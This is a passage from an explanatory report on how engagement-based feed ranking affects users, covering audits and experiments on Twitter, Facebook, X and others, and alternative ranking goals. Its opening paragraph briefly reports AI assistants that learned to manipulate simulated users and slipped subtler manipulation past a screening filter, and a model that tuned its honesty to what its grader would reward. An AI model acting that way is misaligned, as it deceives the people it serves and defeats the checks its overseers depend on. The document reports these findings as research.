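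The users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often real people reward manipulation. Companies also normally combine ratings with other training. Williams and colleagues tried two such safeguards. They mixed in examples of safe behaviour, and they used another language model to filter out bad conversations before training. Both helped in some settings, but in others the assistants learned subtler forms of manipulation that got past the filter. The late version of o3 similarly adjusted its honesty to what it predicted its grader would reward.

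## What experiments show about engagement ranking and its users

Simulated users change only in the ways their programmers allow. Researchers have altered real people's feeds, or paid people to stop using a platform, to learn how engagement-based ranking affects them. The results depend on what the researchers measured. For example, a ranked feed can contain angrier posts without leaving users angrier a month later, and people can spend more time on a feed while liking parts of it less.

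Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people or posts vary around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle to ahead of 54% of people, and a gain of 0.5 SD moves them ahead of 69%.

### Four answers from one audit

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter by comparing people's ranked feeds with chronological ones. In February 2023, they showed 806 American users ten tweets from each of their two feeds, mixed in random order. For each tweet, users said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how it affected their view of each side.

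| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other party | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other party | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own party | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
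| Wish to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The largest difference was in the tweets themselves. Among political tweets, the gap in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. People's choices about whom to follow don't explain this, because the chronological feed already reflects those choices. The researchers also asked GPT-4 the questions about content, and its answers showed the same pattern.

Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement was of some use as a proxy for what they wanted. But they liked the algorithm's political selections less than the chronological ones, which suggests that the algorithm did better mainly on other subjects. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed, though that result alone would not have revealed the dissatisfaction with political tweets.

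Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tested whether its algorithms brought people back. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Selecting for return visits evidently did not remove the posts that upset people. An objective that took no account of readers' feelings would produce this result if upset readers came back anyway.

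The researchers then rebuilt each person's feed from stated preferences. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not, and used the ten highest-scoring tweets as the new feed. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the ranked feed.

However, the rebuilt feed was less hostile mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Participants had, in effect, asked for a feed that was more pleasant but also more one-sided. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them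 already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

The audit is good evidence about what Twitter's algorithm selected in early 2023 and how people reacted to it, but because it captured a single moment for each person, it can't show whether those reactions lasted. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them.

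### What ranking adds to a feed

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment in India on TipTop, a pseudonym for a TikTok-like platform with about 200 million users. Its algorithm normally maximises the time people spend on the platform. From February to December 2023, the platform showed random posts to 2 million users and kept the usual personalised ranking for another 6 million. Kalra analysed the 231,814 who used the platform in Hindi and had been active before the experiment.

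Over a month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts, meaning posts that software rated as rude or abusive enough to drive others out of a discussion. They also spent 35% less time on the platform. Part of the drop in toxic posts came from viewing fewer posts overall, about 212 instead of 247. The toxic share also fell, from roughly 7.7% to 6.5%, a drop of about 15%.

The average combines opposite effects on different users. Among users who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment, those with the usual ranking saw 38 toxic posts in a month and those with random feeds saw about half as many. Among users who had seen the least, those with the usual ranking saw 10 and those with random feeds saw 13. Personalisation therefore showed more toxic posts to people who had engaged with them and fewer to people who hadn't. This supports Lerman's worry that a better predictor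 caters to people's worst reactions, but also the optimistic point that it avoids showing people things that would drive them away.

Kalra also found little sign that the feed had changed people's tastes. Users with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they became 18% more likely to share any toxic post they saw. Kalra estimates that cutting someone's exposure to toxic posts by 1% would cut their sharing of them by only 0.16%. At least on this platform, people seem to have had much of their taste for toxic posts before they used the feed.

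Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one can reduce some kinds of undesirable content and increase others. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. On both platforms, users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. Whether ranking made the feed worse depends on which of these changes matters more.

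### Mood now and wellbeing later

If reading angry posts makes people angry, removing those posts should reduce that anger, at least briefly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X with 1,256 participants in the summer of 2024. They reported the experiment that year in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension used a language model to find posts in each person's feed that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

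Short surveys inside the feed asked people to rate how they felt from 0 to 100. Moving the hostile posts down reduced anger by about 5 points and sadness by nearly 4, and adding more hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. But when the researchers asked at the end how people had felt over the past week, they found no significant difference. The effect on mood probably faded soon after people read the posts.

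Longer experiments have found little effect of ranking on general wellbeing. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching feeds had no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction.

Neither turning the ranked feed off nor turning it on had a significant effect on wellbeing. For people who had been using the ranked feed, the reported figures imply that turning it off improved wellbeing by at most about 0.03 SD. The estimate for turning it on is less precise because far fewer participants had started on the chronological feed. The best estimate is a loss of 0.033 SD, but the data are consistent with anything from a gain of about 0.04 SD to a loss of 0.10 SD. A loss that large would matter a great deal on a platform with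 hundreds of millions of users.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the ranking used by Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election with 9,386 users, and used a browser extension to rearrange or replace posts. Depending on the version, the extension favoured constructive posts, moved insulting ones down or added reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and users rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse. Many people had dropped out of the surveys by the end, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see their ordinary feeds on their phones.

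*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that, surprisingly, hiding toxic posts and comments made people's mental health worse. The experiment ran for six weeks on the same three platforms, with 664 users. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect, so gaps in the feed probably didn't cause the change.

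One possible explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Rude posts often come from friends or political allies, so hiding them also hides what those people are talking about. Consistent with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and almost absent for people who mainly used Reddit, which is organized more around topics than personal connections.

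A result this unexpected from 664 people needs replication, especially since the much larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect on wellbeing across its five versions combined, one of which moved toxic posts down without hiding them. Even so, the smaller experiment is a warning to anyone designing a humane objective. A feed that minimised anger would not necessarily maximise wellbeing, because a post that makes someone briefly angry may also help keep them in touch with others.

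### Political attitudes

Researchers often measure political hostility with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They call the gap between someone's feelings about their own party and the opposing party affective polarization. In the 2020 election study, chronological feeds did not significantly change this gap, political knowledge, or opinions about issues, even though they greatly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram.

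Gauthier and colleagues suggest why turning ranking off might change so little. They also found no effect on attitudes among people who switched from X's ranked feed to the chronological one. But people who switched the other way moved towards more conservative positions. Their policy priorities shifted by 0.11 SD, and their views on the war in Ukraine shifted by 0.12 SD in a pro-Kremlin direction. Their affective polarization did not change.

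X's algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users then followed those activists. Users who later turn the algorithm off still follow those accounts, so they continue to see their posts in the chronological feed. A study that only turns ranking off would miss this effect. However, only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and people who choose it may respond differently from other users. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't fully separate the effect of these follows from differences between the two groups of users.

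Changing a feed according to what its posts contain can affect polarization. Piccardi and colleagues moved or added hostile posts in people's feeds. A week with fewer hostile posts warmed people's feelings about the other party by 2.1 degrees, and a week with more cooled them by 2.5. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American parties. Stray and colleagues mainly promoted or added constructive posts and reliable news. They found a smaller change over six months, narrowing the gap between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. Both teams selected posts by their content, which a chronological feed ignores.

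Ranking can also change what people think *others* believe. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports an eight-week experiment with 2,000 politically committed Bluesky users during the 2024 campaign. Participants received an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. The third feed reduced exposure to hostile and moralising posts and gave people a more accurate sense of what was normal in political discussion. This supports Lerman's suggestion that feeds can make anger seem more common than it is. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a separate controlled experiment with about 1,500 people, in which simple changes to how a feed sampled and ranked posts altered the beliefs participants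 formed.

None of these changes greatly reduced engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, although a larger experiment might have detected one. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The random feed in India, by contrast, reduced the time users spent on the platform by a third. A platform can apparently reduce some of the harm without losing its ability to predict what interests people.

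### Leaving the platform altogether

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' subjective wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations. However, people who deactivate an account lose their friends' news, arguments, adverts and notifications as well as the ranking.

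In a much larger experiment in 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first of those weeks. At the end, both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the past four weeks.

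Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, they are equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD.

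Tracking software showed that participants who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The experiment therefore mostly compares these platforms with TikTok, YouTube and other alternatives, many of which also have ranked feeds. A person who replaced Instagram with walking might gain more. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, so the results may not apply to people who would refuse to leave for the money on offer.

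Some of the harm people avoid by leaving a platform has causes other than ranking, so the benefit of leaving isn't a measure of the harm done by ranking. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite research finding that Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed during that rollout, so engagement-based ranking can't have been responsible. Unfavourable comparisons with other students are a more likely cause.

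The experiments don't show how much of the present harm comes from ranking. Turning off X's algorithm had no detectable effect on wellbeing, while leaving Facebook had a small effect, but the studies differed in platform, year and participants. A better test would randomly assign users of one platform to its ranked feed, a chronological feed or no access, and ask everyone the same questions about their wellbeing.

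### The dispute about teenagers

Public concern centres on teenagers, but both deactivation experiments in 2020 enrolled only adults. Some researchers, including the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, argue that social media has contributed to the decline in young people's mental health. The decline is large. On a standard questionnaire about psychological distress, Americans aged 18 to 24 scored 0.37 standard deviations worse in 2022 than in 2008.

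The Instagram experiment partly supports this side. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD when they left, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. The effect of social media on a whole generation could also be larger than the effect the experiment measured. A young woman who leaves Instagram for a few weeks still has friends who use it, compare themselves with what they see there and arrange their social lives on it.

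Sceptics, including the psychologist Candice Odgers, reply that most of the evidence is correlational. Teenagers may spend more time on social media because they are unhappy. A 2022 meta-analysis by Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues included 226 correlational studies, but even hundreds of such studies can mislead. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own participants, the results differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions.

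The finding about young women is also tentative. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences among the four age and sex groups narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.062). On Facebook, by contrast, the benefits were larger for people over 35.

For men and women aged 18 to 24 together, the benefit of leaving Instagram was about 17% of the national decline since 2008. This comparison doesn't settle the dispute because, as Allcott and colleagues warn, it doesn't show what share of the decline Instagram caused. Five extra weeks without an app is a very different treatment from 15 years of its spread through society.

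The evidence makes it plausible that Instagram slightly harms young women on average. It applies less well to 13-year-olds, whose friendships, sleep and use of the app may all differ. Because the participants left Instagram completely, the experiment can't show whether ranking posts differently would be better for them.

### Effects that individual experiments miss

When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else carries on as before. In India, the random feed reached only 1% of users, so creators had no reason to change what they made. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, as Facebook did when it adopted a new ranking goal in 2018, people who wanted an audience would have to adapt. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect that their alternatives would reduce polarization more if platforms adopted them. But if engagement-based ranking has led people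 to post more angrily, the chronological feed contains those angrier posts too, so comparing the two feeds understates the harm.

Individual experiments also can't release people from the kind of collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, because everyone else stays on the platform.

Average effects can hide severe harm to a small group. If a feed worsened the wellbeing of 1% of its users by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. On a platform with a billion users, 10 million people would be harmed. A simple two-group experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop in the average. None of the experiments that measured wellbeing came close to this size. Researchers can detect such harm more easily by recruiting people at risk, such as those with eating disorders,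 if they know in advance who is vulnerable.

Another limit is duration, since a week is long enough to measure an effect on mood but perhaps not on friendships, sleep or political identity. Earlier ranking also influenced which accounts people follow, so participants in a seven-week experiment may start with years of exposure that being assigned to a control group cannot undo. Finally, Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers.

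### Weak rankers and strong ones

To test whether greater competence makes a recommender more humane, researchers would need to compare weaker and stronger rankers with the same objective and measure how their users fare. None of the experiments described here does this.

The Indian experiment comes closest to testing the effect of competence, because it used a random feed, which predicts nothing, as the comparison. Adding prediction greatly increased the time people spent and the number of toxic posts they saw on average, though people who had seen little of such content before saw fewer. But Kalra mainly measured usage, toxic content and attitudes, not wellbeing. The experiment also can't show what happens when a good predictor improves, which is the change companies are now making. The first improvements over chance may mostly remove posts that nobody wants, while later ones could help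 the ranker identify each person's weaknesses.

The chronological-feed experiments measure wellbeing, but they are a poor test of how a ranker's competence affects it. X's ranked feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the two feeds differ in the posts they draw from as well as in their use of predictions. The alternatives in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed what the feed rewarded, so they are more useful for comparing objectives. A trial registered as *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, whose intervention runs from December 2025 to June 2026, includes mood and body appreciation among its primary outcomes. It also examines how different genres of video affect wellbeing, which could help explain when a feed that predicts viewing more accurately is worse for the viewer.

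A platform could run the missing experiment by keeping its ranking weights and pool of posts fixed and giving randomly chosen groups its prediction models from, for example, 2022, 2024 and 2026. After several months, it would survey everyone's wellbeing. If Lerman is right about these feeds, time spent would rise with each newer model while wellbeing stayed flat or fell. If stronger models mainly get better at avoiding bad recommendations, both would rise. Wellbeing might also rise at first and then fall, as it does in the two-selves model when content becomes more moreish.

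Any one upgrade would probably have a tiny effect, since even leaving Facebook altogether improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 SD. Outside researchers would struggle to recruit enough people to detect it and don't have the old models, but platforms have both the users and the models. Kuaishou's test of OneRec, for example, should have reached far more than the 157,000 people per group needed to detect a change of 0.01 SD. The company would only have to add a few survey questions to a test it was already running.

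## Giving recommenders other goals

If a recommender's goal is separate from its skill at prediction, a company should be able to keep the skill and change the goal. YouTube and Facebook have both done this, saying the change would serve their users, but finding a better goal was harder than replacing the old one.

### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube used to treat a click as a good sign that someone wanted to watch a video, but by 2011 it had learned that people often clicked on videos and then didn't watch them. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos of fans talking in their bedrooms before finding any tennis. YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. It kept the change, and retention (how many people keep coming back) later rose, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals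 in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

Watch time can be misleading too. Goodrow, the YouTube executive, admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. If two people each watch a video for 20 minutes, and one gives it five stars while the other gives it two, YouTube records 40 minutes of watch time but only 20 minutes of valued watchtime.

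YouTube now tells creators that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. The Mozilla Foundation thinks the evidence suggests that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of wellbeing. Outsiders can't settle this because YouTube doesn't publish how much weight it gives viewers' survey answers compared with clicks or watch time.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

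During 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less. In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interactions between friends and family over passive viewing, which research suggested was worse for wellbeing. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal documents that the company also acted out of fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

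The new metric was called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Engineers had little more than a month to choose its weights, according to an internal note from December 2017 that Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and studied whether extra likes or comments led people to post more. On the resulting scale, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment 30. Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 if the two people interacting only shared a group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

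A long comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points whether it consoled the author or insulted them, because a comment counted as significant if it had at least five or so different words.

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list of things that white people supposedly say had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. An internal Facebook memo that November found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, for BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and domains. In April 2019, Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party estimated the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new algorithm. Publishers and parties had their own reasons to blame Facebook, but the company's data scientists also concluded that giving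 reshares heavy weight amplified angry voices.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how much weight Facebook gave the "angry" emoji. An angry reaction was worth five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, before Facebook cut its weight to zero that September. Data scientists had found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, but proposals to reduce the weight failed that year. Once the weight was zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

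MSI was a reasonable proxy for what it was designed to capture. When someone posts that their dog has died, long comments from friends probably do mean more than likes. But Facebook applied the same idea to posts by publishers and politicians, where a long comment often signals a quarrel. Publishers and politicians then learned what the formula rewarded and produced more of it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

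Facebook introduced MSI to improve people's wellbeing, but it also judged repairs to MSI by their effect on MSI. A change that might improve wellbeing could therefore be rejected for lowering the metric. Facebook had been boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In spring 2020, it removed this boost for civic and health posts, and its integrity team, which worked on the quality of content, wanted to do the same for other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

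There is also no evidence that the original change made people happier. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people, which found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. The comparison would miss any harm from angrier posts that reached both groups. Accounts also differ on how the change affected time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 note cited by Metz, time spent looking at the News Feed rose.

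### Predicting survey answers

Facebook surveyed people before choosing its weights, but then ranked posts by users' behaviour. A platform can instead ask some users about particular posts, predict everyone else's answers and rank posts by those predictions. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such system. In randomly selected viewing sessions, Facebook asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no and train a small model to predict them. Its inputs include the main ranker's predictions, such as the chance of a like, and features of the user and the video. The ranking formula then modestly boosts videos with high predicted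 scores and demotes those with low ones.

Facebook had previously guessed people's interests using a simpler rule. When that rule identified a video as a good match, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, ranking by what people said they wanted increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ratings by 6.84%, and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

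The predictions are still rough, since more than a third of the model's supposed matches are wrong. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explain only about 4% of the variation. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. "Worth your time" is a low bar that doesn't separate good posts from very good ones, and people answer differently when asked whether a post is good for the world than when asked whether they like it.

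A perfect match can still be bad for the person watching, as with the dieting videos. Following stated preferences can also be bad for other people. In the Twitter audit, the feed rebuilt from users' answers was more pleasant but also more one-sided.

### Quality ratings

Some platforms also score items for quality, giving each item the same score for every viewer. For news and information, YouTube pays people to assess videos using published guidelines. The assessors consider, for example, whether a video delivers what it promises and whether the speaker has the necessary expertise. Models trained on these assessments then score every video. YouTube uses the scores to override its other signals, because someone might be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. In 2019 it began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In the US, this cut by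 70% the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

In the 2020 election experiments, chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content than ranked ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds already used quality signals, which helps explain this odd result. We therefore can't conclude that ranking by engagement alone would have reduced untrustworthy content. Many workshop participants had instead found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality.

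A quality score also has to be strong enough to change the ranking. Facebook sometimes halved the ranking score of a post it considered harmful. This worked for an average post, which scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post cut from a billion points to 500 million would still be at the top of the feed.

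### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides of a divide value. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of post A, while 45% of each group approve of post B. If the groups are the same size, A has the higher average approval, 50% to 45%. A simple bridging rule might instead multiply the two rates, which gives A a score of 0.09 and B a score of about 0.20, so B ranks first.

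Twitter used a more complicated version of this idea to choose which user-written corrective notes to display under tweets. Its researchers found that people rated the chosen notes as more helpful and that these notes did more to correct false information. Facebook found in 2020 that comments supported by a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those supported by one side.

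The five alternatives in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge included several relatives of this method, and Stray and colleagues report separate results for each one.

| Change to the feed | Effect on polarization (SD) | Effect on users' reported experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts and demote toxic ones | −0.042 | Not significant |
| Add reliable news | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Add posts that challenge political stereotypes | Not significant | −0.064 |

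Promoting constructive posts without demoting toxic ones had no significant effect on polarization. The alternative closest to the Democrat and Republican example, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable, also had no significant effect. That alternative reduced the time people spent on X, whereas the other four seemed to increase it. The estimated effect of all five was to reduce polarization, and the differences among the estimates may be due to chance.

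Bridging is a more limited goal than wellbeing. Someone has to decide which divide matters. A post about an injustice that affects only a minority may never win broad approval, and people can also agree on something false.

### Whether people come back

All these methods require a company to judge posts or ask people about them. A company can instead track whether users return. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, this is more informative than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to start a session, while the impulsive self can prolong it. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arpit Agarwal and others, *System-2 Recommenders*, which tries to separate utility from engagement by modelling when users return. A video that brings someone back within the hour may have triggered an impulse, while one that leads to more visits over the following month is more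 likely to have been useful.

Retention is hard to optimise directly, because each person's decision to return comes after many recommendations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender for "Pins", which are saved images and links. It defines the ideal reward as 1 if the user returns within a set time and 0 otherwise, but replaces this with a proxy, the value of what the user does after opening a Pin. If someone opens a picture of a kitchen, looks closely at three more and saves one, the system could credit the first picture for the save but not for the close looks. The goal is long-term, but the system still learns from behaviour soon after the recommendation.

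The case for retention is that it can reward improvements that a short test would reject. Cunningham and colleagues collect several examples.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than without the change after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality signals for a test group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Less activity after two years |
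| Facebook makes feeds more chronological | Time down 3% after ten days (2018 test) | Time down 20% on average over three months (2020 test) |

Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A team that relied on such a test would have abandoned YouTube's change and might have removed Facebook's quality signals for everyone. Early losses may not always reverse, though. People seem to spend less and less time on chronological feeds, shown in the third row, the longer the feeds run.

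Theoretical work also suggests that some improvements would reduce engagement only slightly. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a system that repeatedly suggests items to one user. In this model, a policy that considers the user's utility achieves nearly the best possible utility with very little loss of engagement, partly because it discovers better items. Real platforms, however, don't know how much utility their users get.

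### Where retention and benefit part

*Retentive Relevance*, a Meta study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, tested which survey question best predicts whether someone will return. It asked people in 18 countries whether a recommended video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Behavioural data alone correctly predicted whether someone would return the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding the answer about "worth your time" made no difference.

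This counts against the hope that a company pursuing retention will automatically give people what they consider worthwhile. People's answers about a video's worth and about returning are correlated (0.63 across users and types of content), but once Meta knows how someone behaves, their opinion of a video's worth adds nothing to its prediction of whether they will return tomorrow. Opinions could still matter over a year. When Meta ranked videos by the predicted answer about returning, sessions per user rose by only 0.03% in two weeks, though reports of bad content fell by about 1.4%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish longer-run value to users.

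People can also return to something they wish didn't exist, as many of the TikTok users in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues did. A retention objective would count their return as a success. This objective improves on counting clicks because it penalises harm that drives people away, but it still does not directly account for users' welfare.

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) uses a simulation to study retention. Its users play a simple game with their neighbours in a network. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing, but when a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy neighbours who are doing well, and anyone paired with a cheat can ask a recommender for a new partner. One recommender's goal is to maximise cooperation, while another's is to maximise the number of requests it receives. The second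 gets more requests by recommending cheats, because users with good partners don't ask for new ones.

In a version with 1,000 users, Carvalho replaced the two recommenders with simple rules. About 52% of users ended up cooperating with the first and 6% with the second. However, requests are a poor measure of retention, and users with only one recommender can't stop using it. The model is more like a dating service that earns money whenever a match fails. It shows how a company can profit from a need it keeps unmet, but not what would happen if the company were rewarded for keeping customers who are free to leave.

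Carvalho then let users switch recommenders by copying their neighbours. The cooperative recommender's share of users grew from 10% to more than half, and cooperation reached 47%. This supports competition as a remedy, but Carvalho's users keep their neighbours when they switch, whereas people who leave most social networks for a better feed also leave their friends behind.

### Controls that users can describe

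A platform can let users set the goal themselves instead of inferring what they want. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. More might use controls that accept ordinary words, like Instagram's "Your Algo" page. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a system by Kolluri and colleagues in which language models assess posts on 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, and users reorder their feeds by those values.

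Suppose someone writes "more repair guides, fewer arguments". A language model could score each post from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request, and the platform could multiply that score by some weight and add it to the post's usual total. In the earlier example, the insult scored 1.05 and the brake guide 0.40. If the insult gets 0 for fit and the guide gets 1, the guide ranks first only when the weight is above 0.65. With a weight of 0.5, the insult would still rank first, even though the model's scores for fit were exactly right.

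The user therefore depends on the company to give the request enough weight, and may not notice if it doesn't. In their 2022 review, Stray and colleagues cite research showing that controls with no effect can still make people more satisfied. Participants in the workshop also doubted that many people would write whole sentences when so few click a button.

Feedback from rarely used controls can still help other users. Facebook users give negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive feedback. In 2022, the company trained a model on signals such as clicks on the X that hides a post, to predict what other users would dislike. Ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

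Users sometimes coordinate to change recommendations for others. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence someone else's feed. According to the paper, this might be useful because a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in its data may miss the tastes of a small group and show its members whatever the majority likes. If enough of the majority also interact with something the small group would enjoy, the pattern becomes strong enough for the system to learn.

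The researchers tested this on data from the book site Goodreads by simulating a campaign in which 80% of readers of popular books added a niche title to their shelves. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed. But the campaign depends on people who know which books others are missing and will make an effort to help them, and the same method would also work for a company with enough fake accounts.

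### Who is to say what is good for people?

People disagree about what wellbeing is, and a company that ranks posts by its own idea of a good life may seem paternalistic. Someone might enjoy political arguments, or think anger is the right response to the news. When Facebook's staff debated the angry emoji, one employee called anger a "core human emotion" and another pointed out that posts that anger people might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

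One reply is that a recommender has to maximise something, so leaving wellbeing out is also a decision about what people see. Defaults also affect what users choose. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. A company therefore can't avoid influencing people by keeping its present default. This shows that engagement is no more neutral than other goals, but it doesn't justify any particular alternative.

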